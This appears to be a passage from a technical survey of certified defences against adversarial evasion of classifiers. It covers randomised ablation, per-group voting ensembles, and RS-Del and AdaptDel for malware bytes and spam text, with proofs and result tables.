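Levine and Feizi also attacked the MNIST classifier with a method that needs only the classifier's outputs. At every step, they gave the attack vote shares from 10,000 random copies of the image, so the randomness hardly interfered with it. The median successful attack changed 31 pixels, compared with 22 for the best earlier defence. A better attack might need fewer changes, but the classifier is proven to withstand eight on a typical image, so the smallest number that fools it is probably between eight and 31.

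Emails are harder to certify than digits because a message contains few of the words in the dictionary. To certify nine changes, enough to cover Lowd and Meek's shortest list of good words, a defender with a 500-word dictionary could keep at most 36 words in each reduced copy, and the vote would have to be almost unanimous. If a message contains 20 dictionary words, about a fifth of its reduced copies would show none of them, which would make it difficult to get a nearly unanimous vote for both spam and legitimate email. Giri and colleagues' malware defence belongs to the same family of defences.

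### One model for each group of features

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, limit how many votes a feature can affect without using random copies. They divide the features into separate groups, train one model on each, and have the models vote. Each feature belongs to exactly one group, so changing it can flip at most one vote.

Each flipped vote narrows the gap by two, because the winning label loses one vote and its rival gains one. The result is therefore certain to withstand half as many changes as the gap, rounded down, with an adjustment for ties. If 16 of 21 models vote for spam and five for legitimate, the gap is 11 and the certificate covers five changes, since spam would still win by 11 to 10 after five flips.

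The certificate involves no sampling, so it holds with certainty. It also holds if the attacker alters the same features in the training data, even in every example, because this affects only the models that use those features. The main proof assumes that the training labels are correct.

Hammoudeh and Lowd compared their method with randomised ablation, using Jia and colleagues' tighter version of the ablation proof. They added two tabular datasets, where the task was to predict a temperature to within 3°C or a house price to within 15%. Each cell lists ablation's result first. The accuracy column compares the two methods when both have the best median certificate that ablation achieved.

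| Data | Features | Median certificate | Accuracy | Time per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 10 → 13 | 64.7% → 75.0% | 5,400 → 7.3 ms |
| MNIST | 784 | 10 → 12 | 93.1% → 96.1% | 680 → 2.9 ms |
| Weather | 128 | 1 → 4 | 75.2% → 85.3% | 310 → 0.10 ms |
| House prices | 352 | 1 → 3 | 67.2% → 84.6% | 380 → 0.35 ms |

Voting by groups did better than ablation on every dataset, probably because each model can be fitted to its own features, while the single ablation model has to handle any random combination. Certifying an input takes one evaluation per model, and the experiments used fewer than 200 models, compared with 100,000 random copies for ablation. But training takes longer, about ten times as long for the 115 CIFAR-10 models as for the ablation model. On the tabular data, part of the gain in accuracy came from using boosted decision trees, which ablation generally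 can't use, but group voting still did better when both methods used linear models.

How the designer divides the features among the models has a large effect. For images, giving each model pixels spread evenly over the picture worked best. Neighbouring pixels tend to carry the same information, so each model gets a rough view of the whole image. On the tabular data, random groups did about as well as planned ones.

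A spam filter's designer would have another reason to choose the groups carefully. A spammer who swaps "cash" for "money" can flip two votes if the words are in different groups, but only one if they share a group. The problem is bigger with Android malware, because each piece of code that Pierazzi and colleagues transplanted could add many features at once. A certificate for three or four features gives little protection against such an attack unless the features added together also share a group.

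The method also needs features redundant enough that each group can classify the input fairly well by itself. If a single feature carries most of the evidence, only one model receives it, and the others vote based on little evidence.

### When bytes can shift

Counting changed features doesn't suit a detector that reads a program as a sequence of bytes. If an attacker inserts one byte at the start of a file, every later byte shifts by one position, and almost every feature changes. A better measure is edit distance, the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another.

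Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, delete each byte independently with probability $q$ and close the gaps, so that the file becomes much shorter. A neural network classifies the remaining bytes, and the defence takes a vote over many such copies. The proof resembles the one for ablation. If an attacker substitutes $r$ bytes, the random deletions remove all of them with probability $q^r$, and the original and altered files then leave the same remains. The expected share of votes for a label can therefore fall by at most $1 - q^r$. Insertions and deletions turn out to be no worse than substitutions, so with two classes and an ordinary majority vote, a label with a vote share of $\mu$ survives any $r$ edits if

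$$\mu - 1 + q^r \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Random deletion is thus enough to protect against insertions, even though the defence never inserts anything.

They tested this on MalConv, a network that reads raw bytes, using a collection of Windows programs. Without the defence, MalConv was 98.9% accurate. The last column gives the largest certificate the formula allows, which occurs when every copy votes the same way.

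| Bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median certificate | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes | 6 bytes |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 bytes | 22 bytes |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes | 138 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes | 692 bytes |

The network could evidently recognise most of these programs from one byte in 200. The votes were so nearly unanimous that the size of a typical certificate depended only on the deletion rate. At 99.5% deletion, the detector was both correct and certified against 128 edits for 91% of the test files. Accuracy fell much more on a second collection, from 98.9% to 86.9% at 99% deletion, so the first results may overstate how well the method works.

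Certifying a file takes on the order of a thousand evaluations, though each evaluated copy is much shorter than the original. The defender can also set the threshold to favour the malicious label, since attackers have little reason to make a harmless program look dangerous. This raised the median certificate for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes at the same accuracy.

Even so, 137 bytes is a small part of a program, and the median certificate covered only about 0.06% of a file. Huang and colleagues argue that small edits still matter, because most of the matches they found with a set of hand-written malware rules depended on fewer than 128 bytes. But a malware author can add far more than that.

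The RS-Del paper also tested six published attacks with no limit on the number of edits, and adapted the gradient-based ones to work against a classifier that decides by vote. Four of the six attacks produced files well beyond the distance that RS-Del could certify. RS-Del had the lowest attack success rate for four of the six. Against one attack that had no known defence, the success rate was 20 percentage points lower than with plain MalConv. The improvement beyond the certified distance was measured only in experiments, so a stronger attack could remove it.

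### Longer texts can lose more words

A single deletion rate suits files or emails of similar length. If the defender deletes 90% of the words, a 200-word email keeps about 20 and a 1,000-word email keeps about 100, which is probably more than the classifier needs. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, raise the rate for longer inputs. A text of $n$ words loses each word with probability

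$$\max\left(q_{\min},\; 1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)$$

so a long text keeps about $k$ words on average, and short texts never have a rate below $q_{\min}$. With $k = 20$, the 1,000-word email loses 98% of its words. By the formula for RS-Del, a unanimous vote could then withstand 34 substituted words, compared with six at a rate of 90%.

Insertions and deletions complicate the proof because they change the length of the text, and so the chance of losing every other word. For each possible combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions, the method calculates the lowest vote share the original label could have. It certifies a distance only if the label wins in every case.

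Huang and colleagues tested the method on SpamAssassin email, two sets of reviews and a collection of unreliable news, using a pretrained language model. Each certificate used 4,000 random copies. Compared with earlier defences that use a fixed rate, the method increased the average certified distance by more than 50% and reduced accuracy on unaltered text by at most two percentage points. The gains were largest for email and news, where lengths vary most. A second version, which adjusts the rate separately for different ranges of length, certified the largest distances.

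They also report that the number of altered texts covered by the median certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a text of 300 words and a vocabulary of 50,000, that corresponds to only about five more edits, because each further edit multiplies the number of possible texts by roughly a million. A certificate for 34 edits doesn't cover a spammer who pastes in a hundred good words, as Lowd and Meek's did, since each added word is an edit.
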